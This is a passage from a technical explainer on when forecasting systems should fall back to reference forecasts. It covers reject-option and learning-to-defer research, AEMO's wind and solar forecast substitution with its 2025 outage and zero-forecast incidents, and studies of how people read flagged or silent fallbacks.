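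*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a worked example with d = 0.2, in which the program names a class only when its probability is above 80%. A rain service using this rule would announce rain above 80%, announce a dry day below 20%, and withhold its answer in between. If d is above 0.5, the threshold falls below 50%, and the program never withholds an answer because one of two classes always has a probability of at least 50%.

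Lowering d reduces errors but withholds more answers. Answers at the threshold are wrong with probability d, so at d = 0.2, withholding answers in another 1% of cases prevents errors in about 0.2% of cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same relation as a curve whose slope equals the threshold, so the first answers withheld bring the largest gains.

The rule relies on the program's probabilities, so it can accept a failed forecast and reject a sound one. On the night of the outage, it would accept "dry" because the model gives rain only a 9% chance, although it would withhold the answer at the 22% that past records support. It would also withhold an answer at the working model's 45% for the stalled front.

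*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds can correct an error that is always present, but an outage comes and goes, so the service would also need different thresholds for different states of its inputs.

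### When the alternative is a reference forecast

Chow's d is a fixed price for giving no answer. A service that falls back to a reference forecast does give an answer, so the price is the loss it expects from the reference, plus any cost c of the switch itself. It should switch when

expected loss of the model > expected loss of the reference + c.

The cost c includes staff time and users misreading the notice, and is expressed in the same units as the score. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for a general loss function, so a rain service can use the Brier score rather than a count of errors.

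This rule is easy to misapply by comparing a model's expected score on one day with climatology's average over all days. When a working model gives a 45% chance of rain, its expected Brier score is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25. If the chance really is 45%, publishing climatology's 30% instead has a worse expected score of 0.27. Climatology's average score in the contractor's example is lower, at 0.21, because most days are easier to forecast than this one.

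The same holds for any calibrated model, so the difficulty of a forecast is never a reason to fall back to an average. To switch, the service needs evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong.

Research on *learning to defer* similarly compares a model with a human expert. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. A rule with a fixed penalty for deferring would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

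Madras and colleagues prove that fixed-cost rejection is the special case in which the expert's loss is constant. Climatology's loss varies a great deal. In the contractor's example, its expected score is 0.13 on days when the working model gives 10% and 0.37 when the model gives 70%.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for answers that are either right or wrong. The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about a case as the model's top class is. The framework also allows a penalty for consulting the expert, which corresponds to c.

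A reference forecast is easier to study than an expert. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs samples of the expert's decisions, while a service can calculate a reference forecast for every date in its archive. The service can then compare the reference's loss with the predictor's under each input condition and learn when the reference does better. Climatology also gives the same answer however a request is worded, whereas *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found that people's accuracy depended on what they learned about the model's deferral.

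Deferring to an expert can be worthwhile even when the model is working perfectly, because the expert may have information that the model lacks. Climatology, by contrast, usually contains less information than the model, so it can be more accurate only when the model uses its information badly. Persistence is sometimes an exception, because the service may still have a recent reading that the model never received.

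### An uncertain alarm

Suppose a check raises an alarm and the service puts the probability of a failure at q. The rain model's Brier score is 0.13 when its inputs are healthy and 0.29 when they have failed, as calculated earlier, and climatology scores 0.21. The model's expected score is then

0.13(1 − q) + 0.29q = 0.13 + 0.16q.

This exceeds 0.21 when q is above 0.5. If switching adds a penalty of 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.23, and the service should switch only when q is above 0.625.

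The threshold depends on the kind of failure the service suspects. A model stuck at 10% scores 0.25, so the service loses less by leaving it in place and should wait until q exceeds 0.67, even if switching carries no penalty. A better substitute lowers the threshold. A service with a tolerant model that scores 0.19 without radar should switch to it when q exceeds 0.375.

To estimate q, the service needs to know how often failures occur and how often the check is wrong. Suppose inputs fail for 5% of bulletins, and the check catches 90% of failures but also goes off on 5% of healthy bulletins. Out of 10,000 bulletins, it raises 450 true alarms and 475 false ones, so q after an alarm is 0.49, just low enough that the service should keep the model. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also goes off, q rises to 0.94; if it finds nothing wrong, q falls to 0.09. Real checks often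 share a cause of error, such as the same wrong clock, so a second alarm usually raises q by less than this.

The service can also blend the two forecasts. If it gives the model a weight w and climatology the rest, the expected score is

0.21 + 0.08w² − 0.16w(1 − q).

The best weight is w = 1 − q, the probability that the model is healthy.

| Probability of failure | Model | Climatology | Best blend | Model's weight in blend |
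|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.138 | 0.210 | 0.138 | 95% |
| 25% | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.165 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.205 | 25% |
| 95% | 0.282 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 5% |

At q = 0.5, the half-and-half blend scores 0.19, while the model and climatology both score 0.21. The blend turns the model's 10% into 20% and its 70% into 50%, which are also the correct chances of rain when we don't know whether the model has failed. When the model gives 10%, it is equally likely to be working, in which case the chance of rain is 10%, or to have failed, in which case the chance is 30%.

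The blend is harder to explain. Readers can understand "the radar is down, so this is the yearly average", and can look the average up. For a blend, the notice would have to say that the radar may have failed, so the service has moved its forecast partway toward the average. The weight would also change between bulletins as q changed.

If that confusion carries a penalty, it can easily cancel the benefit of blending. Suppose a plain switch has a penalty of 0.02. A blend with the same penalty would be the best choice whenever q was above 0.5, but a blend with a penalty of 0.03 would be best only when q was between about 0.61 and 0.65. Blending therefore makes most sense when the users are other programs, or specialists who have read the documentation.

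If an engineer could find out what had happened before the bulletin went out, the service would publish the model half the time and climatology the other half, for an expected score of 0.17. That is 0.04 better than the pure choices, twice the improvement the blend gives.

### Switching back and forth

A service that recalculates q for every bulletin may switch back and forth between forecasts. Suppose q is 0.40, 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.55 over six bulletins. With a single threshold of 0.5, the service starts with the model and then changes forecasts five times. Readers might see 10%, 30%, 10%, 30%, 10% and 30% while the weather outlook stays the same. The three switches to climatology improve the expected scores by a total of 0.032. If each change carries a penalty of 0.02, the five changes add up to a penalty of 0.10.

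Applying the switching penalty in both directions gives two thresholds instead of one. The service should switch from the model to climatology only if climatology is better by more than 0.02 (q above 0.625), and switch back only if the model is better by more than 0.02 (q below 0.375). In between, it keeps the forecast it is already using. Under this rule, the service in the example would have kept the model for all six bulletins. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

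The gap between the thresholds should depend on how long the service expects to stay with its new choice. If a switch will probably last for four bulletins, the penalty for switching is 0.005 per bulletin, and the thresholds move to 0.53 and 0.47. A wide gap suits alarms that turn on and off repeatedly. When a feed has clearly stopped, q is close to 1, and the service should switch at once, whatever its threshold.

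The service should be slower to return to the model than to switch away from it, because a failing feed may deliver one good image and then stop again. It can wait for several good images in a row. It also has to make sure that the model has recovered, since a model that reads a long history may still have a gap in its input after the feed is back.

### Risk and coverage

A service may find it hard to assign a numerical penalty to switching. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the reject option without one. In its *selective classifier*, one part predicts and another decides whether to accept the prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier accepts, and risk is the average loss on those cases. Plotting risk against coverage for every acceptance threshold gives a *risk-coverage curve*.

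A designer can choose a point on the curve by setting a penalty for rejection, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that in all three cases the best strategy is to accept predictions with an expected loss below some threshold and reject those above it. A service that can't set a penalty for switching could therefore decide to fall back to the reference in at most one bulletin in ten, and choose the bulletins where it expects the reference to improve most on its usual forecast.

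In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built a method that takes a maximum error rate from the user and finds a confidence threshold to meet it. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network that was right 93.5% of the time. With the maximum set at 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test cases and got 0.9% of those wrong. The method keeps the error rate within the maximum with a probability of 99.9%, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold.

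Their results also show the diminishing returns that Chow's rule predicts. About half of the newly withheld answers were wrong when coverage fell from 97.8% to 96.0%, but only about 9% were wrong when it fell from 84.7% to 78.6%.

A risk-coverage curve can mislead a service that uses a fallback, because it leaves out the cases that the model doesn't answer. Suppose the photo service replaced every withheld answer with a guess at the base rate, which for ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time. At 78.6% coverage, its overall error rate would be about 20%, compared with 6.5% if it had simply published all the network's answers. Even the least confident answers were right about half the time, far more often than the guess. The service should therefore measure

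coverage × model's loss on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reference's loss on the rest.

Requiring a program to make no errors can reduce its coverage, the share of cases it answers, to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied problems in which one of the candidate rules is perfect. A program can then avoid every error by answering only when all the candidate rules that fit its training data agree. If the number of candidates is finite, the share of cases in which it withholds an answer shrinks as the training data grow. But for linear classifiers, where the number of candidates is infinite, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which any program that guarantees zero error has to withhold every answer.

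### Confidence that outlasts the inputs

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject a prediction. *Ambiguity rejection* applies when the model can't recover the right answer from the input, for example because the classes overlap. The stalled front is such a case. *Novelty rejection* applies when the input is unlike anything in the training data, and they list broken sensors as one cause. A radar image full of static is an example.

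A low confidence score can show that an input is ambiguous, but it is a poor way to detect unusual inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most classifiers learn only how to tell the classes apart, so they hold no information about whether an input is unusual. They suggest a separate filter that checks the input before it reaches the model. Engineers can add such a filter to an existing model, and it makes clear why the system withheld a prediction. However, the filter doesn't account for where the model tends to make mistakes.

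The clear-sky images on the night of the outage would pass both tests because they are neither ambiguous nor unusual, so the service would still need to check their time stamps.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well confidence thresholds work when inputs get worse. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first received up to 18 frames from each video, then only six. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not indicate when it lacks evidence.

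The numbers support a milder conclusion. With fewer frames, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should not have fallen much. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.71 still kept the error rate on accepted answers at about 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The results are more worrying for a variant in which the model saw only the first half of each video. Accuracy fell by five percentage points, but the average probability that the model gave to its chosen answer fell by only one point.

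Satellite images give much stronger evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 image models classified scenes under simulated cloud and other disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that nearly every answer passed a confidence threshold.

Cloud made models trained on satellite and aerial images more overconfident than models trained on everyday photographs. On two datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points for both kinds of model on clean images, but under fairly heavy cloud it rose to 44 points for the satellite models and 25 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues tried three standard remedies. Two could not counteract the overconfidence, and the third roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

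Recalibrating the model may not help a service choose which predictions to reject. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out that if a correction lowers high scores but keeps them in the same order, the service will reject the same predictions at any given coverage. In their tests on corrupted photographs and on tissue scans from a different hospital, the order became less informative as conditions moved away from the training data. They advise pairing selective prediction with a method for detecting such shifts, or with a ranking that remains informative under them.

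*Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee accuracy under every possible shift unless it makes assumptions about the shift or declines to answer some cases. Some methods can reject an entire batch of new data instead of judging each case separately, which suits a dead feed well. Once the service knows that the radar has stopped, it can reject all the model's radar-based forecasts until the feed returns, even when the model reports high confidence.

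### Who gets the fallback

A rule that improves the average score can still make some users worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied confidence thresholds on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. On all five, average accuracy rose as the models withheld more answers, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained less. On a dataset of sentence pairs, withholding half the answers raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. When a model identified hair color in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model withheld more answers.

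The cause was wrong answers given with high confidence. In the X-ray data, for instance, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. A confidence threshold does little to help a group of patients when the model's wrong answers about them are among its most confident.

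Jones and colleagues compared each model with an imaginary one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread its abstentions without regard to group. The real models did worse than the imaginary ones for the worst-off group. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, abstaining helped all the groups. That training requires a record of which group each example belongs to, which doesn't always exist.

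A fallback can add another source of inequality, because the substitute may be worse for some groups than for others. Madras and colleagues make this point about models that defer to human decision-makers. If a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer to that doctor less often on the group's cases.

For a forecasting service, the groups are often defined by location. Suppose four fifths of the rain service's users live within range of the radar. For the rest, the model has always relied on gauges and scores 0.17 whether or not the radar works. If the radar fails and the service keeps the model everywhere, the average score is 0.27. Switching everyone to climatology improves the average to 0.21, but it worsens the score from 0.17 to 0.21 for users beyond the radar's range, whose forecasts the failure didn't affect. Switching only the users within range gives an average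 of 0.20, and no group scores worse than it would if the service kept the model everywhere.

Some places also lose their inputs more often. If the feed fails on 2% of days in the city and 20% of days in a remote valley, and the service falls back correctly each time, its skill over the year is +0.37 in the city and +0.30 in the valley. No switching rule can close that gap. That would take a more reliable feed or a better substitute in the valley. The service should report coverage and skill for each place as well as for the whole region.

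## A working example in Australia's electricity market

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the National Electricity Market in eastern and southeastern Australia. Every five minutes, its dispatch program sets an output target for each large power station so that supply matches demand. To set the target for a wind or solar farm, the program needs a forecast of how much the farm could generate at the end of the next five minutes. Like the rain service, AEMO needs a substitute when that forecast fails. Nobody has time to pick one, so AEMO's systems choose substitutes in an order fixed in advance.

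### Two forecasts for each farm

AEMO makes its own forecasts with two programs, AWEFS for wind and ASEFS for solar. According to AEMO's *Australian Wind Energy Forecasting System (AWEFS) and Australian Solar Energy Forecasting System* (2023), about 30 seconds before each interval the programs collect live measurements from the farm, including its output, the wind speed or sunlight, and the number of turbines or solar inverters ready to run. They then check whether something, such as a limit on a power line, is holding down the farm's output.

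If nothing is limiting the farm's output, the forecast starts from its current output. If something is, current output understates what the farm could generate, so the programs estimate its potential from the weather at the site, using a power curve fitted to the farm's own record, and use the higher of that estimate and current output. For solar farms, they also allow for the morning rise and afternoon fall in output.

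In 2018, AEMO began a trial that let owners submit *self-forecasts*, which often come from specialist firms. An approved self-forecast replaces AEMO's own. To win approval, it has to meet three conditions in AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023):

- It arrives at least 10 seconds before the interval starts, in at least 95% of intervals.
- AEMO can assess it in at least 60% of intervals. An interval normally doesn't count if AEMO held the farm below its forecast, because the meter then doesn't show what the farm could have generated. It does count if the farm sends a good live estimate of its possible output.
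- Its mean absolute error and its root-mean-square error are both no higher than those of AEMO's system.

The third condition uses the right reference, since AEMO's forecast is what the dispatch program would otherwise use. Requiring both mean absolute error and root-mean-square error also guards against rare large errors. A forecast that is always 2 MW off has the same mean absolute error as one that is perfect nine times out of ten and 20 MW off the tenth time, but the second has a root-mean-square error of 6.3 MW, compared with 2 MW for the first.

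AEMO first tests a self-forecast after eight weeks. If the forecast fails, AEMO repeats the test every week, lengthening the test period until it covers the latest 16 weeks. For solar farms, the test leaves out most of the night, when a forecast of zero is almost always right.

After approval, AEMO compares the two forecasts each week over the previous one, four and eight weeks. The self-forecast stays in use if it passes on both error measures over any one of these periods. AEMO explains that one week is short enough to reflect a recent improvement, while the longer periods cover more kinds of weather. The rule is lenient, because a self-forecast that has been worse than AEMO's over eight weeks can stay in use after one good week, and a suspended one can return the same way. If all three periods have too few assessable intervals, the forecast keeps its current status.

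These conditions come from version 4 of the procedure, which took effect in August 2023, and later versions may differ. AEMO had already relaxed the conditions twice. In January 2022 it cut the share of assessable intervals from 80% to 60% and moved the deadline from 70 to 15 seconds before the interval. In April 2023 it moved the deadline to 10 seconds.

### The order of substitutes

The dispatch program can draw on five sources, most of which appear in a flowchart in WattClarity's *What inputs and processes determine a semi-scheduled unit's availability for dispatch?* (2023). WattClarity is a website that analyzes the market. In rough order of preference, the sources are:

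1. The farm's self-forecast, if AEMO has approved it and neither AEMO nor the owner has suppressed it.
2. The AWEFS or ASEFS forecast.
3. A simpler calculation called FCST, which AEMO uses mainly for new farms. It combines the weather at the site and the number of working turbines or inverters with a power curve from the owner.
4. The farm's last measured output, which is a persistence forecast.
5. The farm's previous target, if the output reading is marked as bad.

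If AEMO suppresses an AWEFS or ASEFS forecast because it is grossly inaccurate, dispatch skips the intermediate steps in the list and uses the last measured output.

The substitute also depends on what AEMO needs the forecast for. When AEMO suppresses a forecast in its check on whether reserves will be adequate over the coming week, it uses 0 MW unless staff enter another figure. Zero is cautious there because it prevents AEMO from counting on power that may not come, but a false zero can be dangerous in five-minute dispatch.

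AWEFS and ASEFS can also keep running after losing a single measurement, though some of their defaults bias the forecast in a known direction. If the count of working turbines fails, AWEFS assumes all of them are available, so the forecast may be too high. If the signal that shows whether a farm is holding back its output fails, the programs rely on current output, so the forecast may be too low. AEMO's *NEM Operational Forecasting and Dispatch Handbook for wind and solar generators* (2023) traces most problems with correctly configured signals to a failure between the measuring device and the farm's data connection.

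### March 2025: the forecasts stop

On March 11, 2025, AWEFS and ASEFS stopped working. Corbet (2025) reconstructed the outage from public market data in *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025*. The last normal forecast was for 16:00. From 16:05, the code marking the source of each affected forecast was "SCADA", the name of the system that carries live plant measurements. This meant persistence had taken over. The switch initially affected farms with 3,668 MW of available output. The systems reportedly returned to normal at 09:40 the next morning.

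Persistence is usually a good forecast over five minutes, but this outage ran through a sunset and a sunrise. Suppose 2,000 MW of solar output falls steadily to zero over the last two hours of daylight. Persistence is then about 83 MW too high in every five-minute interval, and the next morning it is too low as output rises. The error doesn't build up, because each forecast starts from a new reading.

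Persistence is less suitable for a farm that has been holding back its output. If the farm has wind for 90 MW but a network limit keeps it at 40 MW, the substitute forecast is 40 MW. The program may then leave cheap power unused when the limit eases.

Self-forecasts appeared to continue as usual during the outage, but they had lost their normal backup. Corbet points out that if an owner had suppressed a self-forecast that night, the program could not have fallen back to AWEFS or ASEFS and would presumably have used the last measured output. An operator therefore needs to monitor its backup forecasts even when the main ones are working.

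### August 2025: the forecasts go to zero

On August 19, 2025, a software update at one forecasting firm set the self-forecasts of 34 wind and solar farms to zero. According to AEMO's formal declaration, quoted by McArdle (2025) in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*, the error lasted from 11:45 to 12:15, with a generation surplus of about 1,550 MW.

The surplus arose because the dispatch program used the forecasts of zero. It gave the farms targets of zero and scheduled other power stations to make up the difference. But a wind or solar farm has to stay at or below its target only when the program attaches a cap, which it normally does when the target is lower than the forecast. Here both were zero, so there was no cap, and many of the farms went on generating nearly as much as before while the other stations supplied the replacement power.

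Too much generation raises the frequency of the alternating current, which AEMO normally keeps below 50.15 Hz. WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025) reproduces AEMO's account of what followed. Frequency left the normal band at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 Hz at 12:06, and at one point the farms were about 1,700 MW above their targets. The forecasting firm found the error and suppressed all its self-forecasts, and AEMO's systems then automatically switched to AWEFS and ASEFS. AEMO also required more of the service that corrects high frequency. Frequency settled back into the normal band after about 19 minutes. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) gives a rounder figure of about 15 minutes.

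The excursion reduced the grid's capacity to absorb other shocks. AEMO warns that the error could have led to a severe incident if a power line or a large generator had failed at the same time. It plans to consider this risk in its 2027 review.

Afterwards, AEMO moved the affected farms to its own forecasts and kept their self-forecasts suppressed until it was satisfied the heightened risk had passed. The forecasting firm changed how it releases software. No requirement existed for events of this kind, so AEMO also proposed that the Reliability Panel, which is responsible for the frequency standard, consider setting one.

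The fallback worked on both days, but in August it started late. In March no forecast arrived, which a program can detect at once. In August a forecast of zero arrived on time. The rules allow a self-forecast to be anything from zero to the farm's registered capacity, and zero is the correct forecast for every solar farm at night.

At midday, however, 34 farms were almost certainly not all about to stop within five minutes. Comparing each forecast with the farm's last measured output, or with AEMO's forecast for the same farm, would probably have exposed the fault in the first interval. This check would raise some false alarms, because a single farm can shut down suddenly when equipment fails or a gale forces its turbines to stop. Raising an alarm only when several farms drop suddenly at once would avoid most of these.

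The procedure has a less formal safeguard, in which AEMO's control room watches for gross errors and may suppress a self-forecast without first contacting its owner. This safeguard depends on someone spotting the problem within minutes, and according to AEMO, it was the forecasting firm that identified the error.

Each farm also goes through approval separately. AEMO deals with owners rather than their forecasting firms, and expects owners to test any new model before submitting its forecasts. Thirty-four forecasts could therefore each be approved even though the same software update could break them all.

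### A short fault in a long average

AEMO's weekly assessment periods end at midnight on Monday. The August fault occurred late on a Tuesday morning, so the next weekly check was more than six days away.

Even then, the check might not have removed the forecast. Suppose the self-forecast for a 100 MW solar farm normally has a mean absolute error of 2.0 MW and a root-mean-square error of 4.0 MW, while AEMO's forecast has errors of 2.2 MW and 4.5 MW. One day the self-forecast is zero for half an hour while the farm generates 80 MW. If AEMO can assess every daytime interval, the results are as follows.

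| Period | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.33 MW | 6.5 MW | Fails both |
| Four weeks | 2.08 MW | 4.8 MW | Fails on root-mean-square error |
| Eight weeks | 2.04 MW | 4.4 MW | Passes both |

One pass is enough, so the self-forecast would stay in use. Under the written procedure, it would also return after a control-room suppression, because AEMO lifts the suppression if the forecast passes the next weekly check. In August, AEMO decided to wait until it was satisfied about the risk. That was stricter than the procedure, and sensible, because average accuracy over two months is almost no evidence of whether a firm has fixed its software.

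### Forecasts biased for commercial reasons

A self-forecast is supposed to describe what a farm could generate, subject only to technical limits. If the owner wants to sell less, perhaps because the price is low, the AEMO handbook says to express that in the farm's bid. Lowering the forecast instead would make a commercial choice look like a lack of wind or sun.

Owners may also have a financial reason to bias their forecasts, because a farm that misses its target can pay more toward the cost of controlling frequency. AEMO's 2023 documents call the method for setting this charge "causer pays". According to WattClarity, Frequency Performance Payments replaced it on June 8, 2025. Under either method, the forecast that gives the lowest bill is not necessarily the most accurate.

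The accuracy test allows this because it measures the size of errors and not their direction. Suppose AEMO's forecast for a farm has a root-mean-square error of 5 MW and the owner's best forecast has one of 3 MW, both with normally distributed errors that average zero. The owner could subtract 3.5 MW from every forecast and still pass. The root-mean-square error would rise to 4.6 MW, and the mean absolute error would be 3.9 MW against AEMO's 4.0 MW. An owner with a more accurate model could add more bias and still pass. If 50 farms each subtracted 3.5 MW, their biases would add up to 175 MW instead of canceling out.

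A proper scoring rule would penalize such shading, but under a pass mark, anyone who can pass comfortably has no incentive to be honest. AEMO could restore some of that incentive by also testing whether a farm's average error is close to zero, both overall and at times when the owner stands to gain from shading.

That would not catch every case, because a low forecast can itself limit a farm's output. Suppose a farm has enough sun for 80 MW but forecasts 50 MW, and the program sets a target of 50 MW. If any more output would overload a power line, the program also caps the farm at 50 MW. The interval still counts in the accuracy test, because the target is not below the forecast. The self-forecast then appears to have no error, while an accurate AEMO forecast of 80 MW appears to be 30 MW too high.

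Assessing motives is more a matter for the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) than for an accuracy test. The AER's *Semi-Scheduled Generator Compliance Bulletin* (2025) has a chapter on forecasting before dispatch.

### A frozen meter

Suppose a solar farm's output meter freezes at 60 MW in the afternoon but keeps marking its readings as good. As the sun sets, true output falls to 20 MW. AEMO's forecast starts from the frozen reading, so it stays too high. Switching to persistence doesn't help, because it repeats the same 60 MW reading.

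The accuracy test measures the outcome with the same meter, so a forecast of 60 MW would seem perfect and a correct self-forecast of 20 MW would seem 40 MW off. If the fault lasted long enough, AEMO could suspend the only accurate forecast it had.

AEMO recognizes that "stuck 'good' quality data" can distort its forecasts. When an output reading is identified as bad, the programs estimate output from the weather and the number of working turbines or inverters instead, so the main difficulty is detecting the fault. A flat-line test alone would raise false alarms, because a farm's output can stay constant for hours at night, at full capacity or under a cap. Comparing a solar farm's output with sunlight works better. If sunlight has fallen by two thirds and reported output hasn't changed, the meter needs checking, unless a cap had been holding the farm well below its potential.

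Odd readings from one farm are easier to miss than a jump in the whole grid's frequency, and outsiders may struggle to explain them. WattClarity's *Suspected (data?) glitch(es) at Wellington North Solar Farm* (2026) reported something strange there on May 23, 2026 and in the days before, but did not establish whether the data were wrong.

A data network failure can disable several substitutes at once, because AEMO's forecasts, FCST and persistence all need live measurements from the farms. On March 23, 2026, a fault in a network belonging to Transgrid, the New South Wales transmission company, gradually cut off all of AEMO's live data from the state. AEMO lists the event as a market suspension. The last substitute on the list, the farm's previous target, doesn't need live readings, but it becomes less useful with each interval as the wind and sunlight change.

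## How people read silent and flagged fallbacks

In the Australian market, a program uses the substitute forecast and treats a persistence forecast exactly like any other. People are less predictable, since a notice may make them more careful, but they may also miss it, misread it or learn to ignore it. Researchers have measured some of these reactions in experiments with wildlife photographs, climate maps and driving simulators. Most of these experiments concern silent degradation or abstention, so they are only indirect evidence of how people respond to a reference forecast that replaces a failed one.

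### Photographs that a model passed to people

Bondi and colleagues tested abstention with and without a notice, using pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife project with motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten pictures contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI model scored each picture for the presence of an animal and deferred to a person when the score fell in a range where people were more likely than the model to be right.

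The researchers recruited 198 people online, showed each of them 80 pictures, and asked whether each picture contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, but the participants did not know that. Each participant saw 20 pictures with each of four messages. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model's own prediction was right for exactly half of them.

| Message | Closest comparison | Accuracy |
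|---|---|---|
| None | Abstention without a notice | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | Abstention with a notice | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | Silent degradation | about 56% |
| Both | Degraded prediction with a notice | about 59% |

The two rounded figures follow from averages in the paper. This only loosely matches silent degradation, because no input had failed. The model was unreliable on these pictures, and the third message showed the model's prediction without a warning.

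The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took it to mean the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. The researchers did not record how long people spent on each picture, which might have helped test this.

Showing people the model's prediction did more harm than good. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points compared with no message when the model was right. On pictures the model got wrong, it lowered their accuracy to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing and 8.7 points below the 50.6% average under the other three messages.

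The harm was larger than the benefit because the same pictures tended to be hard for both people and the model. Without any message, participants already agreed with the model on 69.6% of judgments when it was right but only 44.9% when it was wrong, so wrong predictions could change a larger share of judgments than correct ones could. Seeing the model's prediction also raised agreement more when participants were unsure, by 11.6 points for less confident judgments and 4.5 points for more confident ones.

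If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction without a notice would do as much good as harm if the model were right on about 63% of the pictures. In the project's full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the pictures it deferred, so showing its prediction would probably still have done slight harm.

The notice limited this harm. When participants saw a wrong prediction along with a notice that the model had deferred, their accuracy stayed near 50%. But across all the pictures, participants who saw both a prediction and the notice were about three percentage points less accurate than those who saw the notice alone. This fits the earlier argument that a service should not keep showing a degraded forecast and rely on a warning to correct it.

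Bondi and colleagues doubt that these results will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with different expertise. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the messages combined slightly differently for them. The task took only 20 to 30 minutes, and half the pictures carried the notice. In regular use, reviewers would see only deferred pictures, so every picture would carry the notice, and any extra concentration might fade.

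### White areas on climate maps

White areas in the United States on the Climate Prediction Center's seasonal maps mean "equal chances", the Center's label for a reference forecast based on climatology. On the maps that researchers tested, Canada was also white, but there the color meant that the Center had issued no forecast.

For *Using Visualization Science to Improve Expert and Public Understanding*, university researchers and Center staff first surveyed 131 people from fields that use such forecasts, mostly emergency management and agriculture. Depending on the map, 89% to 98% correctly read white in the United States as equal chances. But 20% to 30% thought white in Canada meant equal chances or near-normal conditions.

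The main experiment compared the original map with redesigned versions. It involved 427 of these end users and 881 members of the public, but only 58 of the end users and 225 of the public saw the original. About two thirds of those 225 misread white in Canada as equal chances or near normal. The end users did better by 45 percentage points.

This mistake matters for a service that has to choose between showing an average and leaving a blank. A reader who read the blank as a forecast of equal chances would have no reason to look elsewhere, even though another service might have had a good forecast for Canada.

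Two of the redesigns put more space between the color scales in the legend so that white no longer looked like part of a scale. The public became much better at reading white in Canada, but end users became significantly worse at reading white in the United States. The researchers found no clear explanation for the decline.

A third redesign printed "equal chances" beside a white box in the legend, rearranged the legend, and removed Canada from the map. The public read white in the United States significantly better than on the original. The label probably helped, but we can't tell how much from this experiment, because the researchers made the other changes at the same time. The redesigned maps also showed an invented forecast, while the original showed a real one. The public read this version's colors for warm and cool conditions slightly less well, and end users never saw it.

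Readers need some background knowledge to understand even a clear label. When asked how many years of data the Center uses to define normal, 44% of end users and 9% of the public answered correctly. End users who knew more about how the Center makes its maps were more likely to read them correctly on most questions. Someone who doesn't know what "normal" covers will learn little from a notice that the forecast has gone back to it.

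The maps used gray where near normal was the most likely class. In the first survey, only about half the respondents understood that gray showed a probability. Most of the others thought it meant conditions would certainly be near normal. A reader told that a fallback forecast is "the seasonal average" could make a similar mistake and expect an average season.

Educated people make such errors too. In *Climate Forecast Maps as a Communication and Decision-Support Tool*, Ishikawa, Barnston and colleagues tested 47 master's students in environmental policy on maps from the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction. The institute also left areas white, meaning equal chances, where its models had little predictive power.

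One map favored above-normal rain in Southern California and below-normal rain in Washington State, and the students had to say which would get more rain. The map doesn't show this, because "normal" is defined by each place's own past. The students had trouble distinguishing the probability of a wet season from the amount of rain, and more than half were not inclined to use the forecasts for crop decisions. A notice about the source of a forecast won't help readers who misunderstand the forecast itself.

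### When an automated car fails

In a partly automated car, the driver is usually the substitute for a failed system. If the car steers badly without warning, the degradation is silent. If it signals the driver to take over, the case is closer to abstention with a notice, because the car returns the task without providing its own substitute.

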